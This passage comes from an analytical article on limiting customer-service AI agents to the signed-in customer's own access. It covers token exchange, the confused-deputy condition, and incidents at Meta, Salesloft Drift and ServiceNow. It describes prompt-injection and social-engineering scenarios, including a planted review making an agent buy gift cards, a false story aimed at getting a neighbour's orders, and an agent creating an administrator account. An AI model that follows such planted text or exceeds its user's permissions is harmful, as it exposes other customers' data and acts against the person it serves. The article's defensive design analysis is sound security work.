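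The agent has to make any changes through the company's API, the set of functions that the website and other programs use to make requests, so the usual rules and logs apply. In a reply to a reader of *AI Agents Security*, Eini gives the example of a customer under 18 who tries to buy alcohol. The code that adds items to the basket should block the sale, even if the model has approved it.

Eini argues that a trick played on one customer is a much smaller problem than a trick played on the company. A grandmother who falls for a phone scam loses her own money, while a bank teller who falls for one can lose other people's. Eini's broader conclusion, that the agent can do no damage the customer couldn't do alone, goes too far, because text written by a stranger could still make the agent act against the customer it is serving.

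Eini is the chief executive of RavenDB, a database company that sells a feature for building AI agents. The version of the post on the company's website ends by inviting readers to try its database. The argument doesn't depend on that product, though, and a company can implement the same design with other software.

### Where the customer's identity comes from

Suppose customer 48213 of the retailer asks about a refund on order 7710. With customer-level access, the request works like this:

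1. The customer signs in, or enters a one-time code sent to the email address on the account. The login system checks the password or code, and the model has no say in the result.
2. The login system starts a session, a temporary record that ties this chat to customer 48213.
3. It issues a credential, a digital key that works only for this customer and soon expires.
4. The model calls the refund look-up tool and supplies the order number, 7710. The tool has no input for a customer number.
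5. The tool's code takes the customer number from the session and sends it to the order system with the order number and the credential.
6. The order system checks the credential and searches for an order that has the number 7710 and also belongs to customer 48213. If it finds none, it returns nothing.

The order system repeats the last check on every call, including the fiftieth in a long chat. The model can safely supply the order number, because a wrong one returns no order, but it can't safely supply the customer number, because any number from 1 to 500,000 might belong to a real person.

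Eini's *A deep dive into RavenDB's AI Agents* shows this with a working ordering assistant for business customers. The developer's code sets the customer's company when the conversation starts. The model can decide to look up recent orders, but it can't change whose orders it gets. *Using AI Agents parameters outside of the model's scope*, also from Eini's blog, describes a shopping assistant whose model receives the customer's language and currency but never sees the customer number. The main protection is that the model can't change the number, whether or not it can see it.

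A model can supply the wrong customer number even if nobody is attacking it. RavenDB's *AI agents* warns that when one AI agent passes work to another, the first agent's model may, by default, make up a value that the second agent needs and nobody has provided. An invented customer number could belong to somebody else, and the second agent would then look up that person's data. Developers can forbid the model to generate a particular value, so that the call fails with an error instead, and this should be the default for customer numbers.

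A company has to limit which fields an agent can read as well as whose records, because raw records often contain details that the website leaves out. Eini's security post suggests telling the agent whether a product is in stock but not how many units the shop has. In the ordering example, however, the agent tells the customer that there are 27 units of one product and 15 of another.

### Checking every call

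Giving an agent a short list of tools isn't enough to enforce customer-level access. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent has and deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values. Approving an agent's use of a refund tool, for example, doesn't establish whether a given customer may have a given amount sent to a given account.

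Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in each call are permitted. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's standard code carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the call was correctly formatted and nothing compared the account with the merchant's real one. Mellafe Zuvic then added a program that made this comparison, and the program blocked the same call.

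The comparison has to use information that the model can't influence. If the model could add an account to the approved list, an attacker could first persuade it to do that. Programming mistakes can also make the comparison fail. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's program compared each payment with a maximum, but let through the special value "not a number" because that value never counts as greater than the maximum. Testing found the mistake, and the program now blocks that value every time, which is a more exact correction than anyone can make to a model's judgement.

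### Token exchange

The credential in step 3 can come from a procedure called token exchange. A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to show who it is acting for and what it may do. *RFC 8693*, an internet standard, defines how a program can trade one token for another with different, usually narrower, permissions.

The retailer's chat software would hold the token the customer received when signing in. It would send that token and one identifying the AI agent to a token service, and request permission to read refunds in the order system. The service would check both tokens and return a new one for that purpose. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds, so a thief who copied it would have little time to use it.

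The new token can take two forms. With "impersonation", the token identifies only the customer, so the order system can't detect that an AI agent made the request. With "delegation", the token identifies both the customer and the agent acting for them. Delegation suits customer service better because the log shows that the AI agent opened the record on behalf of customer 48213. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft proposal for applying existing standards to AI agents, similarly calls for using the user's details in access decisions and recording them in the logs.

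The token exchange standard covers how to request and issue a token, but leaves the retailer to decide what its order system does with one. If the order system checks only that a token permits reading orders, and not whose token it is, the customer can still read a neighbour's order. McGuinness (2026) notes in another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards lack a consistent way to describe an agent acting for a person across different kinds of token. A retailer that uses several suppliers may therefore have to agree the details with each.

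In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 cases in which one agent passes a task to another and an attacker takes complete control of the second agent's model. The hijacked agent could carry out all 8,100 actions in the simulated company with a single broad credential, but an average of only 1.5 with a token narrowed to its task.

The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the researchers assigned, so the test confirms that their software worked as designed. It doesn't measure how often real companies would get the design right. A more useful finding is that the hijacked agent's reach stays the same as the company grows, whereas with a broad credential it grows too. Each check also takes only about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop. If the retailer's 10,000 daily chats made five calls each, checking them all would take about 0.13 seconds of computing a day.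 Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells software of this kind, but they tested a separate demonstration program of about 160 lines.

### How Salesforce ties a tool to a verified customer

Salesforce's Agentforce reaches a similar result by using the agent's tools to narrow access. This is necessary because its customer-facing agents run under their own account, which doesn't automatically have the customer's limits. In one tutorial, for example, Salesforce has the reader give this account standing permission to read a "lifetime value" field on contact records.

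Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* sets rules for developers who package tools, which it calls "actions", for other companies to use. It divides them into two classes:

- A public action returns only public data, such as opening hours, and anyone may use it.
- A private action returns other data or does something sensitive, such as changing a record. Only verified customers may use it.

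After a customer proves who they are, Agentforce stores their ID in a variable called VerifiedCustomerId. Every private action for a customer-facing agent must take this variable as an input and use it to limit all the data the action reads or changes. Developers must not let users set this variable or supply other internal record IDs.

Salesforce's example is an order look-up. The customer types an order number, and Agentforce supplies the customer's verified ID. The tool first uses the ID to find the customer's contact record, and returns an error if the ID is empty or matches nobody. It then collects that customer's orders and searches them for the number the customer typed. If the number belongs to somebody else's order, the tool finds nothing, because it searches only the customer's own orders.

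*Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) applies the same method to a fictional resort. Any visitor can ask the agent about activities and the weather, but a filter withholds the booking tools until the visitor is verified. The booking tool then fills in the verified ID itself, so a guest can't make a booking in someone else's name.

This approach depends on how well the company verifies customers' identities. Salesforce recommends emailing a one-time code, but for less sensitive private actions it accepts an email address together with a private detail about the customer. HubSpot's *Allow the customer agent to access and update CRM data* describes a looser option, "Match email", in which the agent asks for an email address and checks that it matches the customer's record. Anyone who knows another customer's email address could pass that check, and the agent would then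 have access to that customer's data. HubSpot also offers a "Verify email" setting, which is safer for anything private.

One-time codes need a limit on guesses, too. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker with five guesses has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing it. With unlimited guesses and a code that never expired, a program would eventually find it. The company should also keep the code out of anything the model reads, or an attacker could ask the agent for it.

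### Which checks run in code

Salesforce's *Import the Agent and Add Customer Verification*, a tutorial about a fictional delivery company called Pronto, shows what verification adds. At first, the agent follows written instructions to ask for an email address and look up the matching customer. The reader types "my email is alex.morgan@example.com", and the agent shows Alex Morgan's support cases, even though anybody could have typed that address. The rest of the tutorial adds an emailed code and a rule that blocks the case look-up until the customer enters the code.

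Salesforce's *Exercise 4* builds a similar agent and also connects the verified ID to the tools for cases and refunds. The finished agent uses both written instructions and code.

| Step | What controls it |
|---|---|
| Asking for an email address | Instructions to the model |
| Deciding to send a code | Instructions to the model |
| Checking the code the customer enters | Code |
| Blocking the case look-up before verification | Code |
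| Choosing whose cases the look-up returns | Code, using the verified ID |
| Deciding when to offer a refund | Instructions to the model |

Leaving the first two steps to the model does little harm. If an attacker gets it to skip them, the customer remains unverified and the case look-up stays blocked. The refund step is riskier because the model's instructions are to handle refunds "when necessary". The verified ID determines whose refund it is, but a customer could still talk the agent into a refund they don't deserve unless the refund tool also checks the company's rules. This is why Eini's proposal limits what the agent can change as well as what it can read.

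Agentforce has only recently been able to enforce such steps reliably. Salesforce acknowledges that agents built with the earlier version couldn't enforce a sequence of steps, but the new version, generally available since February 2026, lets developers write some steps as fixed code. Kharrat and van Leuken, who manage the product at Salesforce, describe six levels of control over an agent. Written instructions are only the second level, while fixed scripts are the sixth and can include a login check that the agent must carry out whatever the customer types.

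Program code can still contain mistakes. In *Exercise 4*, the tool that emails a verification code also fills in VerifiedCustomerId, before the customer enters the code. A separate variable, IsVerifiedCustomer, becomes true when the customer enters the right code. Suppose a customer verifies their own account and then asks to verify again with a neighbour's email address. If the agent follows the steps as written, sending the second code would replace the customer's ID with the neighbour's, while IsVerifiedCustomer stayed true. The case look-up could then return the neighbour's cases.

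The tools may prevent this in code that the exercise doesn't show. But a safer design would store the ID and the confirmation in one step, after the customer enters the right code.

### The confused-deputy condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the confused-deputy condition in a compact form that helps to show what customer-level access guarantees. *R* is the set of permissions, and the pair (*a*, *b*) belongs to it if *a* may access *b*. An agent that accesses a *target* at a *user's* request is a confused deputy if

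(*user*, *target*) ∉ *R* and (*agent*, *target*) ∈ *R*.

In one example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries, which the agent may look up but the employee may not. Checking the employee's identity doesn't prevent the agent from revealing the salaries, because the employee has signed in as themselves.

The definition also lets us count the records at risk. The agent can be a confused deputy only for records that it may open but the customer may not. At the retailer, the customer may open one record.

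- With staff-level access, *A* contains all 500,000 records, so *A* \ *C* contains 499,999.
- With customer-level access, *A* is the same as *C*, so *A* \ *C* is empty.

If *A* \ *C* is empty, no record can satisfy both halves of the condition. The proof depends only on the permissions, so it holds even if an attacker controls every word the model produces.

In Agentforce, however, the agent's account may have permission to open many customers' records. The condition can still hold for that account, and the agent is safe only if every tool uses the verified ID correctly. A tool that limits its search to the verified customer specifies whose permission it is using, which Hardy's compiler did not do, but the developer has to remember to write that limit each time.

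That gives the developer several chances to slip. Suppose the retailer's agent has 15 tools, and each independently has a 2% chance of a missing or faulty limit. The chance that at least one tool is faulty is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%.

If the agent's credential gives access only to the customer's own data, the order system can apply one check to all 15 tools, so a developer who forgets the limit in one tool doesn't expose other customers' data. The retailer could also build the limit into each tool, so that a mistake in either the credential or a tool would do no harm by itself.

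The condition doesn't cover an agent that reveals one customer's details to another from memory. Siu and colleagues have a separate rule for that, "data isolation", which allows information to pass only to people with permission to receive it.

### Asking for a neighbour's orders

Suppose a signed-in customer asks the retailer's AI agent when a neighbour's parcels will arrive. The customer says that the neighbour is in hospital and that a manager has approved the request, and the model treats these claims as true.

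With staff-level access, the agent searches for the address, finds the neighbour's customer number, opens the orders and reads them out. The order system allows this because the agent's login may open any record. The same story could work for any other address. If the agent returned one record a second, a single chat could copy all 500,000 records in under six days, and 300 simultaneous chats could do it in 28 minutes.

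With customer-level access, the agent has no tool that searches by address, and the tool that lists orders returns only those of the customer in the session. If the customer knows one of the neighbour's order numbers, the model can pass it on, but the order system will find no such order on this account. The system should give the same reply for an order number that doesn't exist, so that the customer can't learn which numbers are real. The model might still invent a delivery date, which would be a bad answer but wouldn't reveal anything about the neighbour.

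Eini compares this to a customer who edits the customer number in a web address, hoping to see somebody else's page. A well-built website blocks the request, but one with a faulty check shows the page, and an agent that relies on the same check would be just as unsafe.

The retailer can test this access limit without using a language model. A tester signs in as one customer, calls each tool directly with another customer's order number, and confirms that every call fails. A program can repeat the test after each software update. Testing whether people can trick the agent with false stories is much less conclusive, because after a thousand failed attempts the next one may succeed. If the access limit works, the agent would not expose another customer's records even if every attempt to trick it succeeded.

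| Arrangement | Other customers' records a hijacked agent can reach | What would let an attacker reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-level account, with limits only in the written instructions | 499,999 | Wording that persuades the model |
| Broad account, with every tool limited to the verified customer | 0 | A missing or faulty limit in one tool |
| Credential limited to the verified customer | 0 | A faulty check in the login, token or order system |

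An attacker who can't get the neighbour's orders through the agent could try to pass as the neighbour, for instance by breaking into the email account that receives the one-time codes. If that worked, the agent would hand over the neighbour's orders. But the attacker would get only one customer's record, and would have to break into another email account to get the next.

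## What do real breaches show about the choice?

A company can rely on an AI agent's judgement to protect customer data, or it can limit what the agent is able to do. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison of these approaches, using two hypothetical agents in place of the real one. The first has the same access as the real agent but judges every request as well as anyone could from the same information. The second believes everything strangers tell it, but code limits it to what the person in the chat is entitled to see and do. In all three cases, the second agent's limits would have prevented much more of the harm than the first agent's better judgement.

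### The Instagram account hijackings

Meta, which owns Instagram, had an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support for people who couldn't log in to their accounts. In spring 2026, attackers used it to take over accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter sent to Nebraska's attorney general on June 5, a locked-out user could ask the tool to email them a password-reset link. The system should have rejected any address that didn't match the one on the account, but because of a bug, it sent the link anyway. A stranger could then choose a new password and log in.

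The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people, including 30 in Maine. The filing dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, an average of about 460 accounts a day for 44 days. The true total may be lower. Meta describes its count of 37 users in Nebraska as an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password may have been the accounts' real owners.

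The start date is less certain. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that people on Telegram had been discussing the weakness since March. April 17 may therefore be only the date of the earliest misuse Meta could identify.

An attacker could have seen the owner's contact details, date of birth, private messages and linked accounts, though Meta doesn't know what anyone actually viewed. Some owners also lost their accounts. Reported victims included the beauty retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Attackers also wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers who published a video of the method claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026). News outlets also listed the Obama White House account among the victims,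 but Meta disputes that attackers took it over this way, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users prove their identity before logging in again. Two days later, more people reported losing their accounts, though some may only just have noticed an earlier theft. The Next Web also noted claims on Telegram that the method still worked.

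### A tricked chatbot or a missing check?

Most news reports described a gullible chatbot. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* described a video in which a hacker asks Meta's support assistant to link somebody else's account to a new email address. Krebs on Security reported that the assistant in the video then sends that address a one-time code for resetting the password. But Meta maintained in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path".

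In both accounts, a stranger supplied a new address, and the system sent that address the means to take over the customer's account. The two versions differ on whether the assistant approved the address itself or passed it to other code that should have rejected it. The video doesn't show which happened, because the chat would look the same either way.

Meta had a commercial reason to blame an ordinary bug, since it had been promoting its AI support assistant for months and had promised in March that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" (Meta, 2026). But it also had good reason to be accurate in a legal notice to attorneys general, and its planned repair fits its explanation. Before relaunching the tool, Meta will fix the check that compares the requester's address with the account. Meta is probably right about where the fault was, but "functioned as intended"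 is too favorable a description of a tool that gave strangers a way into other people's accounts.

Better judgement by the model would have helped only a little. A careful model might have paused before linking a senior military official's account to an unfamiliar address. For an ordinary account, it would have had little evidence to tell the owner from a thief, because an owner who has changed email provider makes the same request. If the model could see the address on file, it might have detected the mismatch, but a line of code can make that comparison every time. The password-reset tool in TACT-Bench had almost the same gap.

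The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* called the attack a confused deputy and, "at its core", a prompt injection. It was a confused deputy whichever part of the system made the mistake, because the attackers used the system's ability to send the reset link to a new address, which they had no right to do. Prompt injection is a poor description, because the attackers typed an ordinary request where customers type requests, rather than hiding an instruction in data.

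The case is therefore weak evidence that AI agents are easier to deceive than staff. The Next Web argued that a human representative would have verified the requester's identity, but the help-desk calls in the Clorox lawsuit suggest that people don't always. Even a careful representative using the same software could have made the same mistake, by entering the new address and expecting the system to reject it if it was wrong.

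### Did two-factor authentication stop the attackers?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it protected people. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reported that the attack appeared to have bypassed it in some cases, while The Decoder reported that the attack had bypassed it entirely.

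The better evidence suggests that this protection worked. Meta said in its letter that attackers could log in only if the owner hadn't turned it on. Engadget corrected its article on June 10 to clarify that attackers had requested password resets for protected accounts but hadn't taken them over. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video also said their method failed against such accounts. They had no obvious reason to understate their success. The early reports may have confused resetting a password with getting into the account.

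Meta's total of 20,225 accounts doesn't add independent support, because Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication. If attackers had got into an account with it, the total would not have included that account.

The second factor limited the damage because it didn't depend on the recovery tool. Even if the assistant was wrong about the requester and the address check failed, logging in still required a code that the attacker didn't have.

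### Why account recovery is the hard case

With customer-level access, an AI agent's permissions normally come from a verified customer's login. Someone who is locked out can't log in, so the agent has only a stranger's permissions, which at the imaginary retailer means reading the returns policy and little else. To restore access, the agent must be able to do something the person asking can't yet do.

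Restricting the agent's tools can make many cases safe. Most websites let anybody press "forgot password" because the link goes to the address already on the account, so a stranger gains nothing. The retailer could give its AI agent a tool that does the same and accepts only a username, which would leave the model no way to supply a new address. Even if an attacker completely deceived the model, the real owner would just get an unwanted email. A tool like this would have prevented the Instagram hijackings without any improvement in the model.

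It wouldn't help an owner who has also lost access to the email account. That owner needs the link sent somewhere new, which is also what a thief wants, so the company must look for other evidence of ownership. Meta's (2025) description of its recovery process mentions familiar devices, familiar locations and an optional selfie video.

Attackers can imitate some of this evidence. MacRumors reported that Meta seemed to treat a requester's apparent location as a sign of ownership, and that attackers who were asked for a selfie used AI to pass the check. Imitation may help explain why the hijackings went on for so long. In March, Meta had described how its AI stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. An attacker who appears to be in the owner's usual location doesn't trigger the new-location signal.

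Suppose 1,000 people ask the retailer to move their account to a new email address, and 20 of them are thieves. If 95% of owners and 10% of thieves can pass the retailer's check, it will admit 931 owners and two thieves, and turn away 49 owners. If the thieves then learn to imitate the evidence, all 20 get in, and their success attracts more thieves. Judging the evidence more carefully won't help, because the thieves' evidence now looks exactly like the owners'. The retailer needs evidence that is harder to copy, or a limit on what a person can do after passing.

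Stricter checks also block many victims who are trying to recover stolen accounts. Meta reported that, in 2025, it raised the relative success rate of hacked-account recovery by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. A company that refused every request involving a new address would protect some accounts from thieves but leave others permanently under thieves' control.

### The stolen Drift tokens

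In August 2025, thieves used the data access of Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, without interacting with the agent itself. Many companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases, where they keep records of customers, sales and support cases. Drift held access tokens for these connections, so it could reach a company's data without anybody signing in each time.

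Salesloft said in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* that intruders had entered its account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code, between March and June 2025. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Salesloft maintained that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, according to SecurityWeek.

Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves then exported large volumes of data from numerous companies between August 8 and at least August 18. They queried support cases, customer accounts, sales opportunities and user details, then searched the results for passwords and keys to other systems. A support case can contain anything a customer or representative typed into it, so one stolen database could help the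 thieves break into another. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on August 20.

A perfect model would not have prevented the theft, because the thieves used the tokens directly. The same theft could have happened through a connected program with no AI in it. That weakens the argument that an AI agent may as well have broad access because a company's other software already has it, since that software's standing access is also a danger.

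Narrower access would have reduced the harm, though not to zero. Suppose the retailer's AI agent received a token for one customer's record at the start of each chat, and the token expired when the chat ended. A thief who copied the stored tokens after closing time would get nothing. A thief who stayed in the system for ten days could copy each new token as it arrived, but 10,000 chats a day would expose at most 100,000 of the 500,000 records. The thief would also have to remain undetected the whole time. With one standing token for the entire database, a single visit is enough. (Short-lived tokens wouldn't help much if the thief also controlled the system that issues them.)

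In the same theft, one limit on access worked, though on a small scale. The thieves also took tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read mail from a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, Google's office software. Larsen and colleagues explain that the tokens could open only accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift, not other mailboxes at the same companies.

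### The ServiceNow flaw

The third case is a software flaw, not a known breach. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported it to ServiceNow on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later on most of the systems it hosts. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the public register of software flaws, describes how someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The entry rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. When ServiceNow disclosed the flaw in January 2026, there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

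ServiceNow's AI agents normally take on the permissions of whoever invokes them, which is close to the outsider design. But AppOmni found that a connection meant for outside AI agents accepted a person's email address as sufficient proof of identity. An attacker could get an administrator's permissions by giving the administrator's address.

An AI agent with a very broad tool made this much worse. ServiceNow supplied customers with an example agent that could create a record in any table, including those that control user accounts and roles. In a demonstration, Costello used it to create an administrator account. AppOmni sells protection for this kind of software, which may have influenced its description of the flaw as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet uncovered. But it also judged that the identity problems carried relatively little risk by themselves. Without the agent, an attacker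 could do little more than send IT support staff a message in somebody else's name. ServiceNow has since removed the agent.

Narrower access would have been more reliable than a more suspicious model. Such a model might have questioned a sudden request for a new administrator account, but administrators do create accounts, and the system had already identified the user as an administrator. If the example agent had been able to create only support tickets, the impostor could have used it for nothing else. The register classes the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits this explanation.

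The case shows the retailer how much customer-level access depends on the login. If its chat accepted an email address as proof of identity, an attacker could get one record by giving a customer's address, but perhaps all 500,000 by giving a manager's. The retailer can prevent the larger loss by making the customer chat accept only customer accounts, so that nobody can use it with staff permissions.

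### How often does this happen?

Three publicised cases aren't enough to calculate a breach rate, because the rate also depends on how many companies run AI agents with access to customer data. Three incidents would be a rate of 0.3% if 1,000 companies did, but 0.003% if 100,000 did. The number of incidents also depends on how one counts, since the Drift theft was a single campaign that may have affected more than 700 organisations.

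The cases are also unrepresentative. A faulty check that exposes thousands of accounts leaves a lot of evidence, and a large company may have to report it. But if the retailer's AI agent accepts one caller's false story and reads out one address, the victim may never find out. Poor judgement could therefore be a common cause of small leaks and still be missing from the best-known cases. Narrow access limits that stop an attack rarely make the news either.

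The cases also don't show whether AI agents cause more breaches than human staff. Account theft on Meta's platforms was rising long before the company introduced its AI support assistant. New York's attorney general counted 73 complaints about account takeovers in 2019 and 783 in 2023, according to a letter to Meta published by the US association of state attorneys general, NAAG (2024). A fair comparison would need the share of recovery requests that ended with a thief in control of the account, both under the AI tool and under the process it replaced. Meta's letter and the Maine filing don't give the number of requests. If the tool handled two million in those 44 days, 20,225 hijackings would be a failure rate of about 1%, but if it handled 200,000, the rate would be about 10%.

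## What should happen when a request needs more than the customer's own access?

Suppose a customer wants to return an unworn $80 coat to the retailer 41 days after it arrived. The retailer accepts returns for 30 days, but the customer explains that they spent three weeks in hospital. A representative can make an exception for orders up to $100, but an AI agent with customer-level access can't, so it has to refuse or get help.

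Other support work needs more than the customer's own access. If two customers claim the same gift card, somebody has to look at both accounts. Internal notes may show what a colleague promised last week. Fraud checks produce information that would be useful to a thief. In Amazon Connect, representatives could have permission to see the decision, type and score from a fraud check on a caller, according to AWS. Recovering a lost account, the task involved in the Instagram hijackings, needs extra access too. A staff login would cover all of this, but several much narrower arrangements would too.

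### Harm within the customer's own rights

Customer-level access also does little to protect the customer in the chat. In the comments under *AI Agents Security*, one reader pointed out that an agent can do damage that the customer could do but never would. A scammer might share a useful-looking prompt with a hidden instruction to buy gift cards and send them to the scammer. If a customer pasted it into the chat, the order system would accept the purchase because customers are allowed to buy gift cards. Even without a scammer, the model could make a costly mistake, such as multiplying a customer's automatic monthly payment by ten.

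Eini agreed that this was a security problem, but called it a risk to the user rather than the system, like the grandmother's phone scam. Customer-level access protects the other 499,999 customers, but the customer in the chat needs some other protection.

Another reader raised the problem of text written by strangers. A customer might ask for "only the drills with no complaints about overheating", which requires the agent to read other people's reviews. If one review contains a hidden instruction, and the agent can change the basket or the account in the same chat, the reviewer can make the agent act against the customer's interests. Eini called this broadly correct.

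It also makes the risk to users larger than the grandmother comparison suggests. A phone scammer has to call each victim, while a single planted review can defraud everyone whose agent reads it. Suppose agents read such a review in 400 of the retailer's daily chats, and in 2% of those chats the agent buys the scammer a $50 gift card. Eight customers would lose a total of $400 every day, although no agent exceeded its own customer's permissions.

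AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, which covers an office assistant, notes that this danger arises only when the assistant can both read content from outside the company's control and take an action that matters. The retailer could remove either condition by letting the agent read reviews only in a chat where it can't buy anything, or buy things only in a chat where it hasn't read any reviews.

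*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep both abilities. A separate run of the model reads each review and can return only fixed labels, such as "good price" or "easy to use", which the software then combines. A malicious review can still get its product every favourable label, but an ordinary glowing review could do that too. However, somebody has to choose the labels in advance, so the customer with the drill question gets an answer only if "overheats" is on the list. Eini suggests something similar, with one agent filtering the products and another recommending one. That split works best if only labels or product numbers pass between the two, because free text could carry the hidden instruction.

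The retailer can also show the customer the item, price and recipient, and ask them to press a button to confirm the purchase. The software should produce that summary from the order itself, since a hijacked model could describe a gift card as a drill. Confirmation is harder on the phone, where the customer has to listen to the details instead of reading them.

### Tools that return a decision

An agent often needs to know what a piece of information implies, not the information itself. To handle the coat return, it needs to know whether the retailer will accept a late return, but not the customer's fraud score.

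The retailer could write a tool called "check late return". The model supplies the order number, and the tool takes the customer number from the session. The tool then looks up the price, the customer's earlier returns and the fraud score, applies the retailer's rules, and returns "approve", "refuse" or "ask a person". The model never receives the fraud score, so nobody can get it to reveal the score.

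Suppose the rules allow each customer one late return a year, within 60 days, on orders up to $100, if the fraud score is low. The coat qualifies, and the agent can offer the refund at once. The refund tool must run the same check again before it pays, because a deceived model could skip the first tool.

The hospital stay doesn't affect this decision. If the tool had an input for the customer's reason, the model would fill it in from the chat, and customers would soon learn that claiming a hospital stay works. The tool is hard to deceive because it uses only facts from the retailer's own records, but that also makes it rigid. A customer who left hospital on day 61 would be refused or have to wait for a person, however good their evidence was.

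Even yes-or-no answers reveal information, because *n* of them can distinguish between 2ⁿ possibilities. Suppose the tool let customers propose any refund from $1 to $128, and approved it only up to a hidden limit that depended on their fraud score. A customer could start near the middle, go higher or lower after each answer, and find the exact limit in seven requests. If the tool takes the amount from the order instead, this doesn't work, because asking again produces the same answer.

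The tool has access that the customer lacks, so it could itself become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. But it runs fixed code and can return only three answers, so it is much easier to check than a model with the same access.

### Access to one case for a short time

Some requests can't be reduced to a single answer. Suppose the customer with the coat claims that a representative promised an extension by phone. The agent would need to read the case notes, which the customer can't see. The retailer could give it access to only that case, and permission to refund up to $80 on only that order, for 15 minutes.

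Cloud software already supports temporary access of this kind. An agent running on Amazon's cloud has a standing role whose permissions apply to everything it does. According to AWS, the agent can also request temporary credentials with a "session policy" that restricts those permissions. A session policy can only remove permissions, so the standing role must already cover every customer's case notes. If the agent holds that role, an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to use all of the role's permissions. It is safer for a separate service to hold the role and give the agent only the restricted credentials.

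The benefit can be large. Suppose 200 of the retailer's 10,000 daily chats need a case file for 15 minutes each. The average number of files open at any moment is

200 × 15 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 2.

An attacker who took over the agent at a random time would therefore find about two open case files instead of half a million. But if the retailer forgot to end the access, 6,000 files would be open after a month.

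*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies (2026), gives an invented example of old permissions remaining valid. A company uses an AI agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts. It grants broad access when the agent starts up, and the agent keeps relying on that decision. An attacker who has compromised a connected scheduling program can then use sensitive account functions, and goes on to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permission at each request. In the coat example, the order system should check the 15-minute limit every time the agent opens the notes or tries to pay.

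Something other than the model must also decide when to grant the access. For example, access could begin when a representative opens the case or the warehouse scans the returned coat. If the agent gets access whenever it asks, a customer who can persuade it to ask can get access too.

The customer's earlier messages create a further difficulty. Christodorescu and colleagues note that when an agent's task and permissions change, untrusted text from the earlier task may still be in the model's input. Clearing the input is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. The retailer could compromise by starting a fresh run of the model with only the order number and the case notes, though the agent might then ask the customer the same question twice.

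A 15-minute limit on access wouldn't solve the problem with the disputed gift card, because the case file contains two customers' details and the agent could easily tell one of them the other's name in that time. A tool that reports only whether another account has used the card would be safer, and a representative could handle the rest of the dispute.

### Where two sets of permissions overlap

An AI agent can also work with only the permissions that it shares with the person using it. In ServiceNow, an agent set up as a "dynamic user" starts with the roles of whoever invokes it. A setting called role masking then removes every role that isn't on the agent's own list, as ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains. If *U* is the set of the user's roles and *A* is the agent's list, the agent runs with

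*U* ∩ *A*,

the roles that appear in both. An administrator can add masks for the workflow that calls the agent and for some of its tools. Each mask can remove roles but never add any.

When the customer with the coat invokes the agent, the overlap can't include late refunds, because *U* doesn't. When a representative invokes the same agent, *U* includes refunds up to $100, so the agent can issue this refund if its own list allows it. Overlapping permissions can therefore limit an agent that helps staff, but they can't give an agent that is alone with a customer any access the customer lacks.

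ServiceNow's alternative, the fixed "AI user", has its own roles, and masking doesn't apply to it. It could refund the coat during the customer's chat, but it could do the same for anyone who persuaded it, which is the confused-deputy problem again. A separate access list controls who may start the agent, but ServiceNow warns administrators that this list doesn't limit what the agent does once it is running.

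Amazon Connect similarly limits AI agents that assist representatives to the permissions that the agent and the representative share, and setting this up can take several attempts. After the Classmethod engineer gave the representative the missing permission, a different error appeared because the tool's output was in the wrong format. An impatient administrator might respond by adding permissions to both profiles until everything worked, which would give the agent nearly as much access as the staff role.

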